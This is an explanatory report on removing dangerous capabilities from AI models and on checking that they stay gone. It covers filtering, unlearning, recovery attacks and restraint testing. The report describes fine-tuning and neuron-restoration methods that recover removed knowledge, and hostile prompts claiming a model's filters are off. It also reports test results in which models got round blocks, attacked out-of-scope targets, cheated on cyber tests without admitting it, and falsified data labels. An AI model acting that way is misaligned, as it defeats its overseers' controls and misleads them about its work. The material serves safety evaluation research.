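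The two attacks also restored different amounts of the filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned protein models on the removed sequences themselves, for up to about 1.3 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly a quarter as many tokens, drawn from 24,453 documents, although their filter had probably removed millions, given the size of the dataset. Tokens in the two studies are not equivalent, since a protein model's token is normally a single amino acid, but the protein models were retrained on a much larger share of what had been removed.

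The difference between the tasks may matter too. A protein model that has seen no viruses still learns general rules about proteins, some of which also apply to viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its average score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery from harmless text, although Wikipedia articles are less closely related to virology questions than non-viral protein measurements are to viral ones.

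Nobody has separated these explanations experimentally. One test would be to fine-tune a filtered language model on all the documents the filter removed. If the model recovered the missing capability as easily as the protein models did, the durability of filtering in language models would depend mainly on keeping attackers from getting the data.

The protein study puts the computing part of the recovery cost R at no more than about $80 for an attacker who already has the data and the skill to use it. The language-model study shows only that one method failed at about $50. In the protein study, the computing cost rose steeply with model size, because larger models need more computing for each token and the larger models tested also needed more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

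The skill needed to remove safeguards from a model may be falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove them from open-weight biological models. It says data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights

A filter keeps or removes each document as a whole, and it wrongly keeps some and wrongly removes others. A dangerous document that it misses can affect weights throughout the model. If a useful document contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter must either remove the whole document or leave the paragraph in. Localisation avoids this choice because the developer trains on the dangerous material but controls which weights it changes, then deletes those weights.

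After each batch of examples, the training procedure computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. It also computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A developer can keep some weights unchanged by setting their gradients to zero.

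Shilov and colleagues do this in a method they call selective gradient masking. They divide the weights into a large general group, w, and a small removable group, v. With η for the size of the step, and leaving aside refinements of the training procedure, the rules are:

- For text labelled dangerous, *v ← v − η ∂ℓ/∂v*, and w does not change.
- For text labelled safe, *w ← w − η ∂ℓ/∂w*, with v set to zero while the model makes its predictions.
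- For unlabelled text, both groups change in the normal way.

After training, the developer permanently sets v to zero. The rule for safe text prepares the model for this by training the general weights to work without v.

Dangerous documents that nobody has labelled can change the general weights, but in practice they mostly affect the removable ones. Once the labelled examples have made the removable weights good at a subject, further text on that subject produces larger gradients in those weights than in the rest, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, it performed about as well in Spanish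 as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage into the general weights shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Another experiment used selective gradient masking to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Two other models were trained on filtered data for comparison. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, while the broad filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter, but less than the narrow one. It also slowed learning in general, requiring 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on other subjects.

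These models are very small by current standards, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than weapons research is from medicine. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models, like filtered ones, to be vulnerable when an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. They call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model consists of many layers, and GRAM adds several small modules, one for each dangerous subject, beside an existing block in each layer. The output of this part of the layer is

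*M₀(x) + s₁M₁(x) + s₂M₂(x) + …*

where x is the input, M₀ is the main block, the other Ms are the added modules, and each s is a switch with the value 1 or 0. If module 1 covers virology, setting s₁ to 0 removes its contribution. A developer can thus give different users different capabilities from one trained model, or delete a module before publishing the weights.

During training, a batch of virology text switches on the main block and the virology module. The module's weights always change. The shared weights, meaning the main block and everything else outside the modules, change only with probability p:

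- *v₁ ← v₁ − η ∂ℓ/∂v₁*, always
- *w ← w − η ∂ℓ/∂w*, with probability p

Here v₁ stands for the virology module's weights and w for the shared weights. General text always changes the shared weights. During general training, the procedure also switches on one random module with a second, smaller probability, so that the model works equally well with modules on or off.

Unlike selective gradient masking, this rule lets labelled dangerous text change the shared weights some of the time. A higher p makes the full model more competent in virology but separates the knowledge less cleanly. Roland and colleagues set p to 0.5 in their main experiment. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four other subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

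Each model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Perfect removal would score 0, but even a model trained on no virology data scores well above that, because knowing general English helps it predict virology papers.

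GRAM came close to data filtering by this measure. In an early experiment with children's stories, it scored 0.95 on average on the special topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for filtering. The 800-million-parameter models again matched filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on those they lost. The same pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects, much as it did in the protein study. Roland and colleagues could do only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and they attribute an outlier among GRAM's results at 5 billion parameters to its settings.

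GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the training data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, while filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). The filter had to treat every unlabelled document as safe. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text, and the virology module apparently absorbed much of the unlabelled virology.

The evidence on recovery is more limited. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 text sequences from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, and found that GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and they expect that a stronger one could partly recover the removed knowledge, including from filtered models. They also measured only how well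 the models predict text, and do not know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would strengthen or weaken the separation.

A simpler method performed almost as well when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model without any of the special subjects, froze its weights, and trained a small add-on for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active at once. A developer who needs only one add-on at a time may have little reason to use GRAM, which is more complex. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a post about the same research, describes it as preliminary and reports that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not used the method in its production models.

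### Unlearning

Filtering and localisation are of no use to a developer whose model has already finished training. That developer can try unlearning, which usually means fine-tuning the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

*L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)*

Here θ is all the model's weights. The forget term falls as the model gets worse on examples of the unwanted knowledge. The retain term rises if the model gets worse, or merely changes, on examples of everything else. The developer chooses λ, and if it is too low, the model loses useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. If it is too high, the model forgets very little.

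The main families of methods differ mostly in the forget term. The oldest reverses training by setting the forget term to *−ℓ*, so that each step raises the loss on the unwanted examples. This loss has no upper limit, so the procedure can keep raising it to the point of damaging the rest of the model. Maximum-entropy unlearning has the more modest aim of training the model to assign equal probability to all possible next tokens when the text concerns a forbidden subject.

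Other methods act on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for dangerous text in a meaningless direction. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that make the activations for dangerous text unrelated to the original ones, while keeping those for harmless text the same. Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker to make the removal harder to reverse. It disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Researchers have also tried to find the components that hold the dangerous knowledge and edit them directly.

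Attackers have usually been able to reverse these methods with little effort. Shilov and colleagues compared several defences against the same attack. They fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as a model that had kept its biology knowledge.

| Defence | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
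| Filtering out biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Roland and colleagues found a similar weakness in maximum-entropy unlearning. The method considerably lowered performance on the removed subjects, but in their test, a short round of fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

A likely reason is the objective, which rewards the model for doing badly on the forget examples while changing as little as possible elsewhere. Training could satisfy this objective by deleting knowledge from many entangled weights, but it tends to find a smaller change that stops the knowledge from reaching the output. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities. Further fine-tuning can remove this wrapper.

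One proposal is to combine unlearning with starting over, by training a new model to imitate an old one on filtered data. The new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights, so hidden knowledge can't carry over through them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a successful proof of concept, but it involved models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps. The method also loses much of unlearning's cost advantage, since the developer has to train another model.

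Unlearning is still useful alongside filtering because the two fail under different attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a biology abstract with each question, circuit breaking stopped the models from using it, but filtering did not. Combining the defences also made the models more resistant to prompts with worked examples. But even together, the defences failed against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts. The added protection may be worth having for a closed model, but anyone with an open-weight model can attempt both steps.

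A low score straight after unlearning is not enough to audit a model, because someone may still be able to recover the removed capability for a few dollars.

### Partial reductions in released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers could filter aggressively because nobody depended on the models. Companies have to keep their products useful, and they report smaller reductions.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an early result from Anthropic. Researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained new models on the rest. The models' accuracy above random guessing fell by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, and they kept their beneficial capabilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%,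 a drop from 55% to 45% would be a reduction of this size, and the model would still know a good deal about the subject.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, measured a smaller effect in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own benchmark, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version. It made twice as many errors, but a user who could check the answers or rephrase the question might lose very little.

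Anthropic also made partial reductions in Claude Opus 4.7, as did Tencent in Hy4. Anthropic says it aimed to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber capability differentially, meaning that its skill at cyberattacks would fall by more than its other skills. This is difficult because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair or exploit it.

None of these reductions removes the capability, and an average score on a developer's benchmark does not establish incapacity as defined earlier. A reduction may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks slower or less reliable, but the developer needs other safeguards to prevent the harm.

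## Checking that a capability is gone

A single clear success shows that a model has a capability. If a chatbot writes a working attack program, testers only need to check that they didn't supply the answer themselves. Failures are much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or further training.

Repeated testing can only put an upper limit on how often the tested method works. Suppose a method succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. Testers who see 300 failures in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the method works less than about 1% of the time, and 3,000 failures would lower the limit to 0.1%. A developer who claims that the capability is absent also needs an argument connecting these failures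 to the methods that testers did not try.

### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues set out such an argument step by step. Testers first list the routes by which the system, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted them. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, or an AI system might earn money online and use it to run more copies of itself. Because testers will always miss some routes, Clymer and colleagues require only that they be competitive with the attackers at finding them. To show that, a developer has to work out who the attackers might be, and how well resourced and motivated they are. A small team of testers may match a lone amateur but not a state laboratory.

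Testers cannot safely find out whether a model can help build a weapon by having it do so. They instead use harmless proxy tasks that a model could do if it were capable of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues suggest answering more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapon development, or opening an account on an online marketplace for small paid jobs without human help. If the proxy is easier than the real task, it causes false alarms, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A harder proxy is dangerous because a model could fail it and still cause the harm. For example, a bioweapons exam might be too hard if an attacker needs help with only two or three of its subjects.

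The system must then fail the proxy tasks even after testers fine-tune it to do them. Testers usually use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate recorded examples of people doing the tasks. This is meant to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden, but it may fail if the model can do the task only in a way the demonstrations do not show, if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or if the training settles on poor weights. Clymer and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well when supervised fine-tuning reliably brings out a capability.

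Testers put less weight on a model's failure after reinforcement learning. This training strengthens whatever led to success in the model's own attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. Testers can check a training procedure by trying it on a model in which colleagues have deliberately hidden a known capability. If the procedure fails to find that capability, its failure to find one in other models is weak evidence that they lack it.

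The incapacity also has to last as long as the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that keeps learning from its users and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infers steps it did not know before. Programmers may also build better software around an unchanged model, for instance to let it plan and check its work. Such software has substantially improved performance in the past. A developer can monitor these changes and withdraw a system that becomes dangerous, but only while its weights are secure.

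Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety. Testers try easier versions of each dangerous task and find the hardest one the system can do. If the system can only exploit a well-known flaw in a practice program, a modest improvement is unlikely to let it break into a defended network. They think GPT-2, an early and weak language model, has a very large margin.

Clymer and colleagues consider this kind of argument practical and potentially strong, but expect it to work only for fairly weak systems. A system that could do half of the intellectual work in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on the testers' list, such as the ability to support itself financially online.

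The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the argument to cyberattacks. It divides the total risk into combinations of an attacker, a kind of harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests only the easiest combinations, reasoning that a system that fails at those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Testing only these saves a lot of work, but it depends on ranking the tasks correctly, and a task that is hard for people may be easy for an AI system.

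The template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxies. In these, a participant breaks into a practice system and retrieves hidden text as proof. The developer must justify the choice of exercises with expert judgment or baseline experiments. The developer then runs automated tests, with or without human oversight, or measures how much the system improves people's performance. For each test, the developer must explain why a poor result reflects a lack of ability rather than a poor attempt to elicit it.

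The AI Security Institute considers this sufficient for systems with low enough capabilities. As scores approach the level at which a system would need stronger safeguards, a small error in how well the exercises represent real attacks, or in where the developer set the danger level, could change the conclusion. The developer then has to add other arguments, such as one about safeguards against misuse. Those arguments usually still depend on some incapacity. For instance, a developer who relies on safeguards against malicious users also has to show that the system cannot cause the harm intentionally by itself.

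### Refusal and ignorance

A model may score low on a proxy task because it refuses to answer rather than because it lacks the knowledge. As the earlier example of 1,000 virology questions showed, the score can depend heavily on whether evaluators count refusals as failures.

Developers can separate the two explanations by testing a model before and after they add safeguards. They first test a version without refusal training, with any outside classifiers turned off, and then test the finished product. If the model scores 70% on open-ended virology questions in the first test and 5% in the second, it has the knowledge and the safeguards account for the difference. If it scores 8% and then 5%, it probably lacks the knowledge, or at least can't be made to show it without more effort than the testers made. A claim of incapacity should rest on the first score, since the second shows how well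 the safeguards resist the particular questions that testers asked.

The version without safeguards has to match the finished model in other respects. For example, an early version that has not been trained to follow instructions may score badly only because its answers are not in the required form. Outside testers also need the developer's cooperation, since companies do not normally give the public access to versions of closed models without safeguards. A model may also underperform on purpose, so the scores of both versions could be too low.

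Comparing a model's scores before and after unlearning does not settle whether the capability is gone, because the score falls whether unlearning removes the capability or only suppresses it. Auditors have to try to bring the capability back. They can ask in other ways, fine-tune the model, or examine its internal workings, which usually takes the most expertise.

### Asking in other ways

Many standard tests of unlearning use plain questions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when someone asks more persistently. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 writers. The writers were invented, so the model could learn about them only from this dataset. The researchers then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of the writers.

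The four treated models scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on the standard measure of forgetting, where a higher score means that a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions is closer to that of a model trained without those two authors. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model write hostile prompts of eight types and revise the ones that failed. Some prompts included a claim that the question was for academic research or that the model's filters were off, and others presented the question as a gap in an encyclopedia entry. A third model rated each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any rating above 0.2 as a successful attack.

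The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, and 87.5% of the time against what Gupta and colleagues call the unprotected base model. Unlearning had therefore made little difference by this measure. Even prompts that simply told the model to answer from its training data worked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts worked least often, at 45% to 70%.

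When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, without any hostile wording, only 2.95% of responses revealed supposedly forgotten information. They warn that this figure is not directly comparable with those from their other tests, because they measured leaks here by word overlap with the correct answer. By contrast, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, citing earlier research, lists multilingual questions among the simple changes that often recover such information.

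The high success rates may partly reflect guessing. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a prompt recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never encountered him might well guess that from his name. The attacking model also revised failed prompts and tried again, so the target model had more than one chance to guess. Attacking a model trained without data on the two authors would help show how often guessing succeeds, but the researchers report no success rate for such a model.

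However, some of the recovered answers are too specific to be guesses. One treated model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. The study shows that some of the information survived, but the success rates do not measure how much.

Gupta and colleagues also checked ten of the automated ratings by hand and agreed with seven. In one disagreement, the rating model gave a score of 0.739 to a response that named the wrong occupations for an author's parents. The researchers tested one small model on 40 questions about invented authors, and do not know whether the results would hold for larger models or real information. They later presented the work in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

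### Training the capability back

Fine-tuning is a more demanding test than prompting because it can restore capabilities that no prompt can elicit. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed an experiment that distinguishes recovered knowledge from new learning. They divided the facts a model should have forgotten into two groups, fine-tuned the model on one group, and tested it only on the other.

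One way to check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model is to fine-tune the model on some of those facts and test it on the rest. If its score on the rest rises, the model must still have held them. The method works if knowing one group of facts does not help anyone work out the other. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a summary of the research, describes how the researchers chose facts that meet this condition. One dataset listed major events and their years, since the date of one event rarely reveals the date of another. For MMLU, a general exam covering many academic subjects, they kept each subject within a single group. From the WMDP questions on dangerous knowledge, they removed any that tested skills or repeated a fact.

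The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. Guessing accounts for part of that figure. A model that scored 80% on a four-option test before unlearning would score about 70% if it recovered 88% of its accuracy. If it had forgotten everything, it would still score 25% by guessing, which is 31% of its earlier accuracy. Even so, most of the knowledge must have remained. Deeb and Roger concluded that no technique they tested could remove a significant fraction of the information from the weights.

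This approach works less well for skills. Practice at finding flaws in some programs also helps with others, so a model that gets better at finding flaws in a second group of programs may have learned the skill during the test. For skills, an auditor still needs the comparison with a reference model described earlier.

Deeb and Roger measured whether knowledge remained in a model, not how much effort it would take to restore. A model that never learned a set of facts would pass their test even if an attacker could easily teach it those facts.

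### Examining the model's internals

An auditor with access to the weights can also look for traces of the knowledge inside the model. Researchers did this in 2024 with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes a model's activations in a meaningless direction. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on a few days' work, found that the method mostly fills the activations with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk with a simple intervention reversed much of the unlearning.

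Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), written as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, reports a broader examination of public models whose developers had tried to make them forget material related to cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the study tested 23 models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual form of the test, which asks for the letter of the correct option, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up.

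Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability that each model assigned to the full text of every option. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. A model that ranked four options at random would put the correct answer first on a quarter of them. A score above a quarter does not by itself prove that a model retained the facts, because the correct answer may sometimes rank first for other reasons, such as its wording.

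Their examination of individual neurons gives stronger evidence. A neuron in these models is a small unit that responds to certain inputs. When it does, it adds

*a(x) · v*

to the model's running computation, where v is a fixed list of numbers and a(x) is how strongly the neuron responds to the input x. The methods that scored best on the usual test made certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, while those neurons stayed weak on other text. The additional activity disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off.

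Gupta and colleagues also tested another group of methods, including NPO and SimNPO, which appeared to let the model calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods damaged the model's handling of unrelated text more.

To test these explanations, Shone and Dunlap reversed the changes. In some of the models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and correct answers that had dropped in the ranking returned to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, Infobae notes. For two other methods, they removed a single direction that unlearning had added to the models' internal activity on cybersecurity questions. The share of questions with the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%, 凤凰网 reports.

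These few dozen neurons are unlikely to contain the knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Restoring a small number probably removes interference with knowledge that the rest of the network still holds. An auditor who finds nothing can't be sure that the knowledge is gone, because a search of a few neurons may miss knowledge spread over many. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the treatment, which outsiders may not have.

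Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they examined public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. As the business magazine Inc. Russia points out, the study also does not prove that complete removal is impossible, because its results apply to particular models and methods.

They do suggest that the usual test may give high scores to the wrong methods. Developers train these models to forget a particular set of texts, but the test questions also cover knowledge that a model could have learned elsewhere. A method that deleted only what came from the texts might score poorly because the model could still answer many of the questions. One that disrupts the model whenever cybersecurity comes up would score well without deleting anything. Shone and Dunlap propose separating dangerous information from the rest during the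 original training, as the localisation methods described earlier do.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

For someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, how dangerous the model could become matters more than where a capability comes from. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company estimated that potential danger (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They simulated a well-equipped attacker by fine-tuning a model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

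For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag exercises, with the ability to write and run code. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biological capabilities available from other open-weight models of the time, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

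This was a more realistic check than testing the finished model's refusals, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. But the result does not strictly show incapacity. The comparison with other open-weight models concerns how much risk the release added, and a model can add very little to what attackers already have and still be able to help them. The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Wallace and colleagues also relied on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues would draw weaker conclusions when that method fails to produce a capability.

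Researchers have since fine-tuned open-weight biology models for a similar purpose. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, used fine-tuning to show how easily protein models recover what filtering had removed from their training data. In both cases the researchers already had suitable data and considerable skill, so their results are better evidence about capable attackers than about novices.

### What a passed check supports

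Suppose that a system passes all of these checks. Its developer can then claim that it was incapable up to roughly the effort that testers made, with the tools and data they had at the time. The word "roughly" matters because testers may not have found the best way to use their budget. Write Ĉ(E) for the best score they reached with effort E. The best score that anyone could have reached with the same effort is

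*C(E) = Ĉ(E) + d*

where d is the testers' shortfall, and the system is incapable up to E only if Ĉ(E) + d is less than h, the score at which the harm becomes possible.

Nobody can measure d directly, but experience with earlier models gives some idea of its size. Suppose h is 60% and testers reach 35%. If outsiders later got about 10 points more than testers did from similar models at the same cost, the claim is fairly safe. If they got 30 points more, the developer has no good basis for it. A low score reached with little effort may therefore be weaker evidence for the claim than a higher score reached by a determined team with a good record.

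The shortfall is also likely to grow with time. Scientists publish new data, programmers write better software for eliciting capabilities, and the same money buys more computing. A claim of incapacity therefore needs to include the date, methods and budget of the tests, so that other testers can repeat them with newer tools and see whether the claim still holds. A developer about to publish a model's weights cannot wait for those results, so it has to leave enough margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

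## Testing restraint before a system is used

To test restraint, evaluators set up a situation in which the system could do something harmful or forbidden, and see whether it does. Because a model can respond differently on each run, they repeat the test many times and report the share of runs in which the system does it. This share estimates the system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in that kind of situation.

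OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security exercises and planted an easier target in a part of the test system they were not permitted to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned exercise in only 1.3% of runs and so nearly always had a reason to cheat. This is evidence of restraint only if Astra was able to attack the target, which it probably was, since OpenAI likens the effort required to that of the easier exercises.

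| Situation | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action | Retrying the action or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error stops the task | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| An easier target lies outside the assigned exercise | Attacking it | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
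| Office tasks offer chances to overstep | Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI deliberately chose difficult situations and ran the first three tests without the finished product's safeguards. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for estimating how often either misbehaves in ordinary use.

Scoring the runs can be difficult too. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report this when asked, so evaluators have to examine the record of what a model did. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

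### A common scale for propensities

A rate from one staged situation does not predict what a system will do in another. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a measure that different tests can share. They start from a standard model in educational testing:

*P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*

Here θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability overtakes difficulty. More ability never hurts in this model. A tendency is different, because a system can have too much or too little of it. An investment adviser that avoids all risk turns down good bets, and a reckless one accepts bad bets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

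*P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))*

In this version, θ is the strength of the tendency. The first σ term is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. The factor A makes the probability reach 1 midway between the limits. Making the curve steeper for narrow bands keeps the probability near one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the model for abilities.

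Suppose a model that prefers red is asked to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the model can have a wider range of preferences and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model estimate the limits for each question from a written guide, on a scale from −3 to +3. They then found the value of θ that best explained each system's right and wrong answers. They tested twelve models on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They also instructed the models to show each tendency to different degrees. The correlation between the instructed and measured tendency was at least 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.12 for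 one model's introversion.

Adding propensities to ratings of the abilities each question required also helped predict which questions a model would get right. On kinds of tests the prediction program had not seen, accuracy rose by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it did not clearly improve on familiar kinds. The gain is small, but none of these tests was about propensities, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when systems carry out long tasks or deal with people and other systems.

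Instructions easily shifted these tendencies. If a few sentences can make a model more reckless, a measured propensity applies to the model only under particular instructions, and a developer has to state which ones. The single value θ also describes a typical strength, so two systems with the same θ could differ greatly in how often they do something extreme.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to 28 propensities, including conformity, need for power and Machiavellianism. Its 8,376 multiple-choice questions are set in high-risk fields such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question offers one answer that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the tendency, and one that is wrong for another reason. A language model wrote the questions with intended limits, and a second model estimated the limits without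 being shown the intended ones. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

That comparison checks the questions, not any AI system. Another weakness is that choosing an answer about a cyberattack differs from declining to carry one out with working tools. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues themselves criticise earlier propensity tests for relying on questions about what a system would do. Tests that place a system in a staged situation with tools give better evidence of restraint, though they take more work to build.

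### What a clean record allows

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with a small failure rate p has about an e^(−np) chance of passing all n trials, which falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. The same limit applies to the success rate of attempts to bring out a capability when all n attempts fail.

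After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people then used the system 100 million times, it could fail 30,000 times. To lower that upper limit to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before its release, ran one simulated research task enough times to catch a rare failure. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, which puts the upper limit on its falsification rate for that version of the task at 0.015%, with 95% confidence.

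Running one task many times gives a precise rate for that task but little information about others. The 3/n limit applies to a system's overall use only if each kind of situation is about as common in the trials as it will be in that use.

Suppose that a system fails in 1% of long tasks and never in short ones, and that only 50 of 10,000 trials are long tasks. The testers have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. That limit is correct for the mixture of tasks they tested, but if long tasks make up 20% of real use, the actual failure rate is 0.2%, or 200,000 failures in 100 million uses.

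The limit also no longer holds when users search for failures. If one wording in a million gets past a system's refusals, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 99% chance of finding none, but an attacker needs to find only one.

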